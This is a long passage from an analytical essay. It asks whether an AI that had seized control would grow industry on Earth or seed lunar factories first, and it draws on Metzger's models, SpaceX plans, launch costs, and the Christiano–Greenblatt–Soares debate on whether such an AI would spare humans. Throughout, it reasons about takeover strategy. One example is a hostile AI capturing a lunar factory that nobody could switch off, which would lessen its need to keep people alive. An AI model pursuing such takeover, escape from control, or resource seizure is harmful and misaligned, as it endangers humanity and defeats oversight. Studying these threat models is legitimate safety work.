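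The fifth generation also stores material for six ships to carry 72 tonnes of equipment to Ceres, the largest body in the asteroid belt. The trip requires a delta-v of 9.5 km/s, so with hydrogen and oxygen engines the fleet needs about 1,400 tonnes of propellant, more than 19 tonnes for every tonne of equipment. The total is still less than 3% of the fluids the lunar plants would have produced by then.

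In the model's slow version, landing 12 tonnes over about 20 years leads to 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 robots. In the fast version, 41 tonnes lead to as much as 40,000 tonnes of equipment and 100,000 robots.

### What drives the result

The two outcomes differ so much because the machines build at full speed in the larger one and at half that speed on average in the smaller one, which leaves time for experiments and repairs. Halving the speed makes the final industry about 250 times smaller because each generation builds the next. Six successive halvings alone give a factor of 64, and fixed needs such as construction equipment take a larger share of a smaller output. Metzger and colleagues found that half speed was the slowest at which the industry could still meet its goals with a new generation every two years, so the case that needs only 12 tonnes has almost no margin.

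The most important parameter is the mass of the equipment divided by how fast it can make parts. The main runs assume that each printer makes half a kilogram an hour. Commercial printers at the time made 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms an hour, and at that speed a generation could take as long as ten years. Adding printers helps only up to a point, because the printers also have to make more printers. A 300-kilogram printer that makes 0.1 kilograms an hour and runs 70% of the time needs about six months to print its own mass. Metzger and colleagues give three months, but their own inputs imply six. They propose printing molds and casting most parts in aluminum or iron, which they expect to reach one kilogram an hour easily. This seems plausible, since casting is a fast and old process, but a foundry would add mass.

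Sunlight matters almost as much. If the factory were away from the poles and had power only 40% of the time, its growth would fall by more than a factor of ten. An AI following this plan would probably have to settle near the poles, at least until it could store energy or generate it another way.

The robots' speed mainly affects how much cargo must be sent from Earth. If assembly took three times as long, the cargo would be about 83 tonnes, because the early generations would need many more robots. If assembly were three times as fast, 12 tonnes would be enough even for the fast version. The planners could also accept slow robots and let the process take six to eight years longer.

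An advanced AI would remove some of these limits more easily than others. It could replace the human operators, who become a large expense as the number of robots grows, and would probably diagnose failures and plan assembly better than they do. It might also design better printers. But it could not shorten the lunar night or extract metal without energy, so its advantage would depend on how much of the delay came from poor engineering.

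Metzger and colleagues project that lunar industry could triple its energy use every year after the end of their model. The fifth generation uses about 10¹⁵ joules a year, a hundred-thousandth of US energy use. At that growth rate, space industry would use more energy than the United States in 11 years and about a million times as much after another 12.

Tripling every year means doubling about every seven and a half months. At that rate, if industry on Earth doubled once a year, waiting for ten doublings there would delay the AI by nearly four years. If doubling on the Moon took ten years, the same wait would save it 90 years. The speed of a 3D printer could therefore determine which path is faster. The long projection deserves much less confidence than the comparison, because it assumes that growth in a small spreadsheet model would continue for decades in places where nobody has run a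 factory.

### Later revisions

Metzger repeated the argument, with a few changes, in *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016). In this version, 42 tonnes of cargo lead to as much as 100,000 tonnes of equipment. He calls this a saving of more than 20,000 to 1, but the two figures give about 2,400 to 1. He describes the model as simplistic and says its purpose was to encourage a larger study, which nobody had funded.

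He was more cautious about sending robots alone, and recommended starting next to a crewed outpost because machines break and the original model might prove "far too simplistic" if nobody were there to repair them. He still thought people were a convenience and not strictly necessary. This objection is somewhat weaker for an AI with capable robots, but the robots would need enough tools and spare parts to repair one another, which would make the seed heavier.

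The new paper bases its cost estimate on the International Space Station, which cost about $150 billion and weighs about 420 tonnes, or roughly $360 million a tonne. Landing one tonne near a lunar pole takes about four tonnes in low Earth orbit, so at the station's cost per tonne the equipment would cost $17 billion to $60 billion. Metzger expects the real figure to be lower, since factory robots don't need life support and many would be identical. An outpost would cost much more, but he puts the whole program at less than 30% of the combined civil space budgets of the countries that built the station. Even if the true cost were several times his estimate, it would be small compared with an economy that had first grown a thousandfold.

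He thought the technology was ready for a start. One of his examples was a Fanuc factory in Japan where robots built about 50 other robots a day and could run unsupervised for up to 30 days. Freitas and Zachary had also cited Fanuc in 1981, when it planned a robot factory with 100 supervisors. That is real progress, but the factory can buy its materials and components from other companies. It shows that robots can assemble robots, which is the easiest part of what a seed has to do.

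Metzger's later work also covers more conventional business. *Economics of In-Space Industry and Competitiveness of Lunar-Derived Rocket Propellant* (Metzger, 2023) models an industry whose equipment comes from one planet and works on another, and examines whether rocket fuel from the Moon could compete with fuel from Earth. He still supports the faster plan, though. Space Settlement Progress' *Rapid bootstrapping for faster ignition of off-Earth industry development* summarizes a series of posts in which he calls for governments and private backers to build up space industry deliberately, before it can pay for itself. He expects growth to be slow if companies must profit at every step. An AI that cared about resources rather than profits would have no reason to take the slow route.

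### Growth without a precedent

One objection to these plans is that no economy has ever grown as fast as they assume. A reply follows from Metzger and colleagues' view that a country's industry is limited by its land, energy and ores, and by the number and education of its workers. Space supplies the land, energy and ores, and automation removes the limit on workers, because robots can build more robots and copy any skill that one of them has learned.

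This is a good answer to the historical objection, because people take about two decades to raise and train, while the first lunar robots would take months to build. But removing one limit only lets an economy grow until it reaches the next. In the lunar model, the next limits are printer speed and hours of sunlight, then chips. An economy on Earth that doubled every year would be just as unprecedented, so the objection also applies to the Earth-first path and gives little help in choosing where to start.

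### SpaceX's lunar factories

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, now says it intends to build factories on the Moon. Musk described the idea on February 2, 2026, when the company announced it was buying xAI, his AI company. His short-term goal was to launch satellites carrying AI computers from Earth, The Portugal News (2026) reported. Later, factories on the Moon would use local material to make more of these satellites, and a mass driver would launch them into space. Musk thought this could add 500 to 1,000 terawatts of AI computing a year, according to Mexico Business News' *SpaceX Acquires xAI in Move to Integrate AI and Starlink*. The lower figure is about 160 times the rate at which the United States uses energy, based on the total that Metzger and colleagues cite. Later that month, Musk said SpaceX had put its planned city on Mars on hold in favor of a "self-growing city on the Moon",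 as Newser's *Musk Says He Plans to Build Factories on the Moon* reported.

He returned to the plan on August 4, during the company's first earnings call since its shares began trading in June. "We are going to land a lot of tonnage on the moon," he told investors. According to *SpaceX serious about building factories on the moon* (Wall, 2026), SpaceX first wants a million of the satellites, called Starmind, in orbit around Earth. Robots would then expand manufacturing on the Moon and build the mass driver, and eventually SpaceX would launch satellites made there.

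The lunar factories would begin by making components, according to The Indian Express' *SpaceX plans to build factories on the Moon, says Elon Musk*, and SpaceX has given no detailed plan for the robots that would do the work. Musk spoke of making solar panels and radiators, which are large and fairly simple. Chips would presumably keep coming from Earth for some time, much as they do in Metzger's early generations.

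Musk told investors that all this would happen "faster than you think". Kovac, in *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*, notes that Musk's timelines often slip. Patrick Suermann, a professor of construction science at Texas A&M University, told Kovac the idea was reasonable because satellites need less fuel to leave the Moon than to leave Earth. That is true, but the fuel savings begin only after someone has built a working factory, and Suermann assumed a lunar plant as productive as those on Earth.

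SpaceX's progress since August has been in Earth orbit and on the ground. Its large new rocket, Starship, flew its first paying mission and released 26 communications satellites (Teslarati, *SpaceX delivers blockbuster Q3 results as Super Intelligence segment booms*, 2026). In the third quarter, SpaceX spent $16.4 billion of its $19.6 billion in capital spending on AI (Sriram, *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, 2026). Its AI business earns money mostly by renting computing capacity to other AI developers.

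SpaceX, the one large company that talks about lunar factories, plans to build its first satellites on Earth and launch them from there. This is some evidence for the Earth-first path, since SpaceX knows the cost of rockets better than almost anyone. But a company has to earn money from existing customers and cannot wait a decade for a seed to grow, so its choices tell us little about what an AI that could wait would do.

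The plan also relies on far more cargo than either seed design. Musk said in his February post, quoted in Satellite Markets' *SpaceX Acquies xAI* (2026), that all the world's rockets put only about 3,000 tonnes of payload into orbit in 2025. He now expects Starship to launch more than a million tonnes, and perhaps eventually ten million a year. A small seed would not need this growth. If each tonne landed on the Moon requires four tonnes in orbit, the 2025 launches could have supported about 750 tonnes there, given suitable landers. That is the mass of seven of the 1980 factories, or about 60 times the cargo in Metzger's smallest case.

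## The case that the order is a choice with a small price

The cases for Earth and for space both depend on which path is faster. The answer might matter little to an AI that had already taken effective control, because nobody could stop it from building in both places and it could decide how much of Earth to use. Several people who study AI takeover argue that such an AI could reach space without ruining Earth, and that limiting its use of Earth would delay it only briefly.

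### How long the delay would be

The earlier guess of about a month's delay comes from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who was replying in 2023 to *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Christiano agrees that an AI developing as fast as it could would wreck the human habitat and kill many people along the way. He thinks the damage would more likely come from rapid industrialization ruining the climate than from Earth freezing after the AI surrounds the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), as Soares describes. But he thinks the AI could keep Earth livable by accepting that short delay. In total, he thinks killing humans would gain the AI between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion of its resources.

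He adds that the delay would be hours or days on MIRI's views, which he finds implausible. Presumably, an AI that could build everything extremely fast would lose less time by working around people.

Ryan Greenblatt reaches similar figures in his 2025 notes for Redwood Research. He thinks keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's industry by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, and that the AI would give up well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. It would give up the most by preserving Earth's environment, though Greenblatt still expects that to take less than a billionth. It would give up less by keeping people in shelters while industry boiled the oceans around them, and perhaps only about a trillionth by scanning people's brains and running them as software.

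Of these, only preserving the environment would require the AI to limit industry on Earth. In an exchange with a reader, Greenblatt suggested that the AI could expand at full speed until it could build shelters, pause while it moved people into them, and then carry on. So an AI could follow the Earth-first path and still keep humanity alive without giving up much, though few people would want to live in the shelters. Greenblatt separately estimated that sparing the planet, by doing more of the growth in space, would take less than three years and probably less than one.

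Neither Christiano nor Greenblatt calculates the delay. Christiano says the answer is complicated and depends on how quickly AI develops, while Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort. If industry doubles every year on Earth and every two years in space, as assumed earlier, moving ten doublings off Earth would add ten years. The AI could shorten the delay by doing some of that growth on Earth without making the planet unlivable, but a month still looks optimistic unless machines can double much faster than once a year. A patient AI, though, would lose very little even by waiting ten years.

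### Where the billionth comes from

The largest long-run cost of delay comes from the expansion of the universe. Distant galaxies are moving away from us, and the expansion is speeding up, so a ship that leaves later can reach fewer of them. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates how many. Light that leaves Earth today can only ever reach galaxies that are now within about 16.5 billion light-years, a region that contains about 20 billion galaxies. The radius of this region shrinks by about one light-year every year, measured on today's scale of distances. Because volume depends on the cube of the radius, the share lost each year is

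3 × (1 / 16.5 billion) ≈ 1 / 5.5 billion

Ord rounds this to one part in five billion, and puts the yearly loss at about three galaxies. Using his rounded figures, the price of a delay is:

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Galaxies lost, on average |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 1 in 60 billion | a quarter of one |
| One year | 1 in 5 billion | 3 |
| Three years | 1 in 1.7 billion | 9 |
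| Ten years | 1 in 500 million | 30 |
| A century | 1 in 50 million | 300 |

A loss of one billionth therefore corresponds to a delay of about five years. Greenblatt's figure is correct for any delay he considers likely, and Christiano's range covers delays from less than two days to five years. Even if both have underestimated the delay by a factor of a hundred, the loss is still tiny.

The speed of the ships hardly affects these shares. Ships traveling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth of the volume, but each year of delay would shrink that volume by about the same proportion as for faster ships. Ord concluded in *The precipice* (2020) that the loss gives humanity no reason to rush. He later calculated that a year's wait would be worthwhile if it made the ships faster by one part in five billion, or about six centimeters per second for a ship near the speed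 of light. An AI might therefore spend years improving its ships before launching any, and somewhat slower industry during that time might make no difference to it.

All this assumes that machines can travel between galaxies. *Eternity in six hours* argues that a civilization spread around its own star could launch missions to the entire reachable universe with modest amounts of energy. If that is wrong and the AI can never leave the solar system, the result is about the same, because the Sun will shine for roughly another five billion years and one year is again about one five-billionth of that. Ord's figures also depend on the standard model of cosmology, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. He warns that the limits would need reanalysis if it does not.

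### Why a small price might still be too much

Soares's main objection is that the AI does not have to choose between Earth and the rest of the universe, because it "can just harvest both". If it is indifferent to people, it will take anything worth more than the effort of taking it. He recalls from memory that burning the biosphere would yield about as much energy per square meter as ten days of sunlight. If he is right, the biosphere holds very little energy, but an AI that placed no value on plants and animals would have no reason to leave it.

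Soares also argues that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and that killing them would be easier than watching them forever. Christiano thinks an advanced civilization could reduce the danger from humans to almost nothing using less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter points out that even several AI guards per person would use little energy compared with keeping the people alive. These replies are persuasive if the AI is already secure, but during a takeover, or soon after a partial one, people could still do real damage and the AI might not have guards to spare.

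Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, took on the argument from the size of the solar system in 2024. Seen from the Sun, Earth covers about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sky. This is the area of Earth's disk divided by the area of a sphere as wide as its orbit:

πR² / 4πd² = (6.4 × 10⁶ m)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹ m)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

An AI that left a gap in its Dyson sphere to let sunlight reach Earth would give up that fraction of the Sun's energy. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but he won't send a stranger $77 just because he would have plenty left. Similarly, the size of the solar system gives an indifferent AI no reason to leave Earth its sunlight.

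This is a sound reply to people who think the solar system's size alone makes us safe. It has less force against Christiano and Greenblatt, who rely on the AI having some reason to accept the loss. For an AI that plans to settle other galaxies, the lost sunlight is also negligible compared with the loss from delay. A one-year delay loses it about three galaxies, or some 300 billion stars if those galaxies are like ours, while the gap in the Dyson sphere loses it less than a billionth of the light from one star.

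In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that sparing us "wouldn't be that expensive" for the AI, but they add that it would not be free, so the AI would need a reason to do it. They also expect the AI to begin its work on Earth and people to die simply because they are there, even if the AI only wants a few solar systems. That assumes the easiest route to those solar systems involves stripping Earth. If a small seed factory is enough, the easiest route might leave most of Earth alone for a while.

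The two sides disagree mainly about whether the AI would care about people at all. Christiano expects an advanced AI's preferences to be messy, and sees many ways for it to end up caring slightly about the civilization that created it. He compares this with how humans spend far more than a trillionth of the world economy, about $100 a year, on animals, works of fiction and gods that most of them think don't exist. Soares replies that making an AI care even a little, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care about something resembling humans, but expects it to then build an improved imitation of us rather than keep the originals.

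Greenblatt thinks there is about a 70% chance that an AI that has taken over would have some small motive to keep people alive and that the motive would be enough. This includes the possibility that others, such as aliens it meets later, would offer it something in return. One reader of his notes accepted the argument's structure but could not put the chance of even slight concern above 10 to 15%. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, call it overwhelmingly more likely that AI would kill everyone. Greenblatt still expects about half of all people to die if AIs take over, partly in the takeover itself, when it would not help that sparing them later would take few resources.

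Another reader objected that a small share of the universe is still enormous. A billionth of 20 billion galaxies is 20 galaxies, and an AI might slightly prefer that Earth survive but care much more about having 20 galaxies. Greenblatt answered that he means a kind of concern that would lead the AI to give up a small share of its resources, however large they are. He thinks most people have this kind of concern, since few would kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. But an AI that added up the value of everything it could build would probably not have it. Nobody knows which kind of concern training would produce, and this matters more to the argument than whether the delay is a month or a year.

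### When a short delay becomes expensive

A short delay would matter much more in a race between AIs. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Moving a few days faster barely changes the total amount of resources, but it can give one AI a much larger share if the others don't speed up too.

Suppose two AIs have equal industries that double every year, and one of them pauses for a month to protect people. Its industry will be about 6% smaller than its rival's. If the two later divide space in proportion to their size, the AI that paused gets 48.6% instead of 50%. It loses nearly 3% of what it would otherwise have had, which is more than a billion times the loss from the expansion of the universe. If industry doubled every week, the rival would be about 20 times as large after a month's pause.

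The gap could also widen after the pause. With ordinary exponential growth, the ratio between two industries stays the same. Forethought considers what happens if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, using the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the starting size and k sets the pace. Under this equation, a rival that starts 5% smaller will have grown only about 20-fold by the time the leader has grown a thousandfold. Trade and copied technology would reduce the gap, and Forethought thinks copying is the best reason to doubt that a leader would pull away like this. Its essay is about countries and companies, but the same doubt applies to AIs that can steal or imitate each other's designs.

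Forethought also considers it plausible that a race for the solar system would be winner-takes-all. Arriving early might bring lasting advantages, and a leader that credibly promised to respect its rivals' territory might meet little resistance. But rivals could see this coming and claim resources of their own. In a winner-takes-all contest, an AI that paused for a month could lose everything, so only one that cared enormously about people would risk pausing.

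A race to control the solar system would not necessarily start in space. In the comments on *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a forum post about such a contest, one reader thinks that whoever starts building a Dyson swarm first would have a high chance of decisive power over everyone else. Another guesses that Earth has so much room for growth that the contest could be over before anyone leaves. If the second commenter is right, racing AIs would put most of their effort into building as fast as possible on Earth, where people would be in the way.

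All the AIs would be better off if they could agree to slow down together. If they all paused for a month, none would fall behind, and each would lose about one part in 60 billion of its eventual resources. Greenblatt therefore counts a race as a danger only if the AIs cannot coordinate and any one of them would lose a substantial share by protecting people. But an agreement among AIs would protect people only if some of the AIs wanted it to. As one commenter under Soares's post notes, they could instead divide the universe among themselves and leave humans out of the negotiations.

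Even without rivals, an impatient AI can lose a lot by waiting. If it discounts the future at a rate r per year, a delay of t years loses it a share 1 − e^(−rt) of the total value. At 5% a year, an ordinary rate for a human investor, a one-month delay loses 0.4% and a one-year delay loses 4.9%. Greenblatt says a tiny motive to spare people stops being enough once a month's delay loses the AI much more than one part in a million. A loss of one part in a million per month corresponds to a discount rate of about 0.0012% a year, so an AI with an ordinary investor's discount rate would be far too impatient for such a motive to make it wait. Greenblatt thinks there is about a 30% chance that an AI would spend a thousandth of its resources on keeping people alive, but at 5% a year even that would justify a delay of only about a week.

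An impatient AI would also have little interest in galaxies that take millions of years to reach. It would build mostly on Earth, so impatience favors the Earth-first path and means the AI would give up more by holding back. Greenblatt points out that impatience could also help humans, because an impatient AI would gain less from a long struggle for power and might be more willing to accept a deal.

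Greenblatt's last exception is neglect. People and organizations are bad at acting on very small priorities, even ones that need few resources, because each takes some attention to arrange. An AI might slightly prefer that humans survive and never act on it. He thinks this is unlikely, since an AI running a vast industrial expansion should be better than we are at handling minor tasks.

### Developing space sooner

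In passages quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk*, the economist Noah Smith proposes making space cheaper before any of this happens. He suggests speeding up the development of space so that humans and AIs compete less for scarce resources. Space is much less hostile to robots and computers than to people, and Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos are already trying to put data centers there.

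Smith offers this as an addition to alignment. He also suggests letting a fairly smart AI rewrite its own goals, so that it could make itself content and stop wanting more. That might not be enough, because according to Yudkowsky and Soares's website, an AI with many goals will keep looking for resources if even one goal has no natural limit, or if it can never be quite certain that it has succeeded. An AI would also judge any change to its goals by its existing goals, and might refuse the change.

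Whether developing space would help depends on the kind of AI. It would not save people from an indifferent AI, which would use the improved space industry and take Earth too. It would make little difference to a patient AI that cared slightly about people. If early investment cut the doubling time in space from two years to one and a half, while industry on Earth still doubled every year, moving ten doublings off Earth would delay the AI by five years instead of ten. Its loss would fall from two billionths to one billionth.

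The proposal would affect an impatient AI's decision more. At a 5% discount rate, the same improvement would cut the loss from holding back from about 39% to 22%, which could matter to an AI that cared a good deal about people. In a race with yearly doublings, an AI that held back would end up about 32 times smaller than its rival instead of 1,000 times. Few AIs would accept either, so faster space industry would ease the pressure of a race only if it grew nearly as fast as industry on Earth.

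Smith's plan could also help a hostile AI. An AI that took control of a working factory that people had already built on the Moon would have robots and a power supply that nobody could easily switch off. It would depend less on industry run by humans, and so would lose one practical reason to keep people alive in the early stages. A small space industry might not be worth much to the AI, but Smith's plan needs a large one, which would be.

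The plan would also have to start early, because a seed factory that doubled every year would still be small after a decade and would do little about an AI that took over before then. A nearer benefit is that computers in orbit don't compete with people for land, water or grid electricity, which would be useful even if every AI obeyed its owner. But companies would at first build the satellites on Earth, so the plan would begin by adding to industry here.

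## Launch: how much can be lifted from Earth, and at what cost

Building up industry on Earth helps an AI in space only if rockets can carry what that industry makes. The rockets that exist as of late 2026 could lift the mass of a seed factory within months but would need centuries to lift a million tonnes.

### The rocket equation

A rocket moves by throwing mass backward, and it has to carry that mass until it throws it. The rocket equation gives the cost of doing so:

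Δv = v × ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here Δv is the delta-v, v is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ is the rocket's mass with full tanks and m₁ is its mass with empty ones. A low orbit requires a speed of about 7.8 km/s. The rocket also works against gravity and air on the way up, so it needs a delta-v of about 9.4 km/s. If its exhaust leaves at 3.5 km/s, then

m₀ / m₁ = e^(9.4 / 3.5) ≈ 15

Propellant makes up 14 of every 15 tonnes of a rocket on the launch pad. The remaining tonne is tanks, engines and cargo. Rockets can carry more cargo by flying in stages and dropping the lower stage when its tanks are nearly empty. Even so, Starship burns roughly 5,000 tonnes of methane and oxygen to lift a planned 100 tonnes of cargo.

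A rocket's starting mass rises exponentially with delta-v because the propellant burned early has to lift the propellant burned later. A journey with twice the delta-v would need a starting mass about 215 times the final mass, so engineers try hard to refuel along the way.

### Energy and price

A kilogram in low orbit has about 33 MJ more energy than one on the ground. That is nine kilowatt-hours, or less than a dollar's worth of electricity. Starship's propellant costs perhaps $10 per kilogram of cargo, because the rocket uses most of its energy on its own fuel and structure.

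Customers pay several hundred times as much. Tunguz's *spacex s1 analysis* puts a launch of SpaceX's Falcon 9 at $67 million. The rocket can lift about 23 tonnes if SpaceX discards the whole rocket, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its stock market listing in June 2026. When it keeps enough fuel to land its lower stage, it lifts about 17 tonnes, so the price is nearly $4,000 per kilogram. The prospectus also cites NASA figures of $2,700 per kilogram for the first Falcon 9 in 2010 and a historical average of $18,500. After inflation, customers pay about what they paid in 2010, although SpaceX now flies some lower stages more than 30 times.

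Part of that price is profit. SpaceX's launch business lost $657 million in 2025, but it would have made a profit without the $3 billion it spent developing Starship. The rest of the price pays mainly for vehicles, staff and launch sites. Suppose a rocket costs $100 million to build and lifts 100 tonnes. The vehicle adds $1,000 to the price of each kilogram if it flies once, but only $10 if it flies 100 times without major repairs. More frequent flights also reduce the fixed costs per kilogram. A launch site that costs $1 billion a year to run adds $1,000 per kilogram at ten 100-tonne flights a year and $10 at a thousand.

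Reuse saves little if repairs are slow. Reuters' *SpaceX Starship returns to landing pad from orbit* reports that NASA's Space Shuttle needed extensive refurbishment between flights and lost its external fuel tank every time. Falcon 9 still loses its upper stage.

SpaceX aims for Starship to cut launch costs by at least 99% from the historical average, to $185 per kilogram or less. But the satellite analyst Tim Farrar, quoted in *Starship's path to reusability looks murky after SpaceX's S-1* (2026), warned that a launch could cost as much as $100 million as long as SpaceX had to build a new upper stage for each flight.

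| Cost of reaching low orbit | Dollars per kilogram | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity equal to the energy gained | 1 | Physical minimum |
| Starship's propellant | about 10 | Rough estimate |
| Starship, reusing everything | 185 or less | SpaceX's target |
| Starship, losing the upper stage | up to 1,000 | Farrar's estimate |
| Falcon 9 | 3,000 to 4,000 | Price in 2026 |
| Historical average | 18,500 | NASA's figure |

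An AI that owned the rockets would not have to pay a launch company's profit, and robots might replace most of the staff. It would still have to build and repair the rockets, so its costs would depend mostly on how often each one could fly.

### Starship's record by November 2026

Starship has flown 15 tests since 2023. The current version, V3, first flew in May 2026. It lost one of its six upper-stage engines but released 20 dummy satellites on a suborbital path, according to The Spokesman-Review's *SpaceX's upgraded Starship V3 completes debut test flight from Texas* (2026). Starship's fourteenth test, on September 28, was its first paying mission and its first flight to reach orbit. An engine shut down early during the climb, and SpaceX cut the mission short, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test* (2026).

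The fifteenth test, on November 13, also carried 26 satellites. The upper stage circled Earth for 22.5 hours before the launch tower's arms caught it. The arms had made three earlier catches (Boyle 2026, *Baby, She's Back! SpaceX Catches a Starship From Orbit for First Time*), but this was the first of an upper stage, the part that Falcon 9 discards. The booster was also supposed to return to the tower, but it came down in the sea.

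SpaceX has recovered each stage of Starship, but never both from the same flight. No upper stage has gone to orbit twice, and Reuters reports that the heat shield still cannot be reused without work. SpaceX also has yet to transfer propellant between two Starships in orbit, which it must do before one can land on the Moon.

The 100-tonne payload is also a design figure. According to The Standard's *SpaceX spending on Starship tops 15 billion*, SpaceX said the cargo bay could hold up to 60 of the new satellites. The two orbital flights carried fewer than half that number.

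Falcon 9 still carries nearly all the mass launched to orbit. SpaceX launched 1,517 tonnes on 113 flights in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Первый коммерческий старт Starship, 113 запусков ракет, 11 100 спутников* (2026), a Russian summary of its third-quarter results. The company says it has launched more than 80% of all mass sent to orbit every year since 2023. If that share held in 2026, the world was on course to launch at most about 2,500 tonnes that year, compared with Musk's figure of 3,000 for 2025.

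### Sending a seed

Getting from low Earth orbit to the Moon's surface takes a delta-v of about 6 km/s, made up of roughly 3.1 km/s to leave for the Moon, 0.9 to enter orbit around it and 2 to land. An upper stage with an exhaust speed of 3.7 km/s must therefore leave Earth orbit with about five times the mass it lands.

An empty Starship upper stage weighs perhaps 120 tonnes, so landing it with a 100-tonne seed factory would mean landing 220 tonnes, which would take about 890 tonnes of propellant. If each tanker brought 100 tonnes, the ship would need nine tankers to fill it before it left, for ten launches in all. If the tankers brought only half their planned load, the total would be 19. The 12-tonne seed would still need about six launches, because most of the landed mass is the ship.

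These counts leave out propellant that boils away while the ship waits. Demotivateur's *SpaceX va construire une base spatiale de 100 milliards de dollars* mentions projections of up to a dozen refueling flights for NASA's first planned Moon landing with Starship. That mission also has to lift its crew back off the Moon, so a one-way cargo flight should need less refueling.

A smaller lander would be much more efficient. At Metzger's ratio of four tonnes in low orbit for each tonne landed, the 12-tonne seed needs 48 tonnes in orbit. One Falcon Heavy, flying since 2018, can lift about 64 tonnes. The 100-tonne seed needs 400 tonnes in orbit, which SpaceX would take about ten weeks to launch at its 2026 pace. The ratio is optimistic, since even with hydrogen engines it leaves almost no mass for the lander's own structure, but a ratio of five or six to one would change little.

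At Falcon 9's price per kilogram, lifting 400 tonnes would cost about $1.6 billion. Ten Starship flights, at Farrar's figure of $100 million each, would cost $1 billion. Both are far below the tens of billions of dollars that Metzger allowed for building a smaller set of lunar equipment. Launch cost therefore has not kept anyone from sending a seed, although someone would first have to build a suitable cargo lander or finish Starship's refueling system.

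### Sending a million tonnes

Lifting a million tonnes to low orbit would take 10,000 fully loaded Starship flights. All the world's rockets together would need more than 300 years to lift that much mass at their 2025 rate. Landing the same mass on the Moon would take 100,000 flights, assuming nine tankers for each cargo ship.

An economy of today's size could supply the propellant for 10,000 flights, which would be about 50 million tonnes. Roughly 11 million tonnes of that is methane, equal to 0.4% of the natural gas the world produces in a year. Making and chilling the oxygen would use less than a thousandth of the world's electricity.

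A complete Starship contains around 400 tonnes of metal, mostly stainless steel. If SpaceX threw each one away after one flight, 10,000 flights would use four million tonnes, about 7% of the stainless steel made each year. If each vehicle flew 34 times, the record the prospectus gives for a Falcon 9 booster, 300 vehicles would be enough and the amount of steel would be trivial. They would still need about 11,500 engines, since each Starship has 39. Engines are much harder to make than tanks, so reuse matters more for them.

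SpaceX has begun planning launch sites for this scale. In August 2026 it announced a $100 billion spaceport in Louisiana with ten pads. Construction should begin in 2027 and launches in 2029, according to SlashGear's *'Spaceport Of The Future'*, which also reports that SpaceX made 170 launches in 2025. In October, Musk said the site alone would eventually launch 10,000 Starships a year, but he gave no date (Tesla Mag, *10 000 lancements de Starship par an depuis la seule Louisiane*, 2026). Each pad would have to launch almost three times a day to reach that rate. At one launch a day from each pad and 100 tonnes per launch, the site could send up 365,000 tonnes a year.

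Tesla Mag compares Musk's number with the US aviation regulator's forecast of 10,000 launches and reentries a year nationwide by 2035. A Starship flight that returns to Earth would count as both a launch and a reentry, so the forecast may amount to only about 5,000 flights.

Damage to the atmosphere could limit launches more tightly than the supply of fuel or steel. Metzger cites estimates that Musk's plan for settling Mars would involve at least seven times the launch rate at which scientists expect significant damage to the ozone layer. He adds that nobody had measured how soot from methane rockets affects the upper atmosphere, and that governments might cap or tax launches. An AI that had taken control could ignore both problems if it cared little about people, but not if it was trying to keep Earth livable.

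The table applies the same assumptions to shipments of different sizes, each sent within one year:

| Shipment | Starship flights | Methane, as a share of world gas output |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tonnes to the Moon | 10 | Negligible |
| 102,400 tonnes to the Moon | about 10,000 | 0.4% |
| 1 million tonnes to the Moon | 100,000 | 4% |
| 10 million tonnes to the Moon | 1 million | about 40% |
| 4 billion tonnes to low orbit | 40 million | about 15 times the total |

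The second row is the large seed from the earlier comparison, which an AI could send after letting industry on Earth double ten times. Sending it would take as many flights as Musk wants to launch from Louisiana in a single year. World launch capacity would have to grow between 140-fold and 340-fold, depending on whether the AI used efficient landers or Starships. If the rocket industry doubled every year, that growth would take seven or eight years. The rest of the economy could stay roughly the same size, because rockets are a small part of it now.

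Launch requires much more industry on Earth only when the yearly cargo to the Moon reaches several million tonnes. An AI that built most of its machines on Earth and shipped them out would soon reach that amount, but one that sent a seed, or even a thousand seeds, would not.

### Journeys that start in orbit

Most of the difficulty of space travel is in reaching low orbit, a few hundred kilometers up. From there, a ship can reach some asteroids with less propellant than it needs to land on the Moon, because a small asteroid has so little gravity that the final descent takes almost no propellant.

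| Journey | Delta-v, km/s | Starting mass per tonne arriving | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low orbit to the Moon's surface | 6 | 5 tonnes | 3 to 5 days |
| Low orbit to the easiest near-Earth asteroids | 4 to 5 | 3 to 4 tonnes | Months to 2 years |
| Low orbit to Ceres | about 10 | 15 tonnes | 15 months |
| The Moon's surface to open space | 2.4 | 2 tonnes | Days |

The masses include the ship's own structure and assume an exhaust speed of 3.7 km/s. The travel time to Ceres, 1.3 years, is for the path that uses the least propellant, which is half of an ellipse that touches the orbits of both Earth and Ceres. Real missions have often been slower. NASA's OSIRIS-REx spacecraft took more than two years to reach the near-Earth asteroid Bennu and brought back about 120 grams of it seven years after launch.

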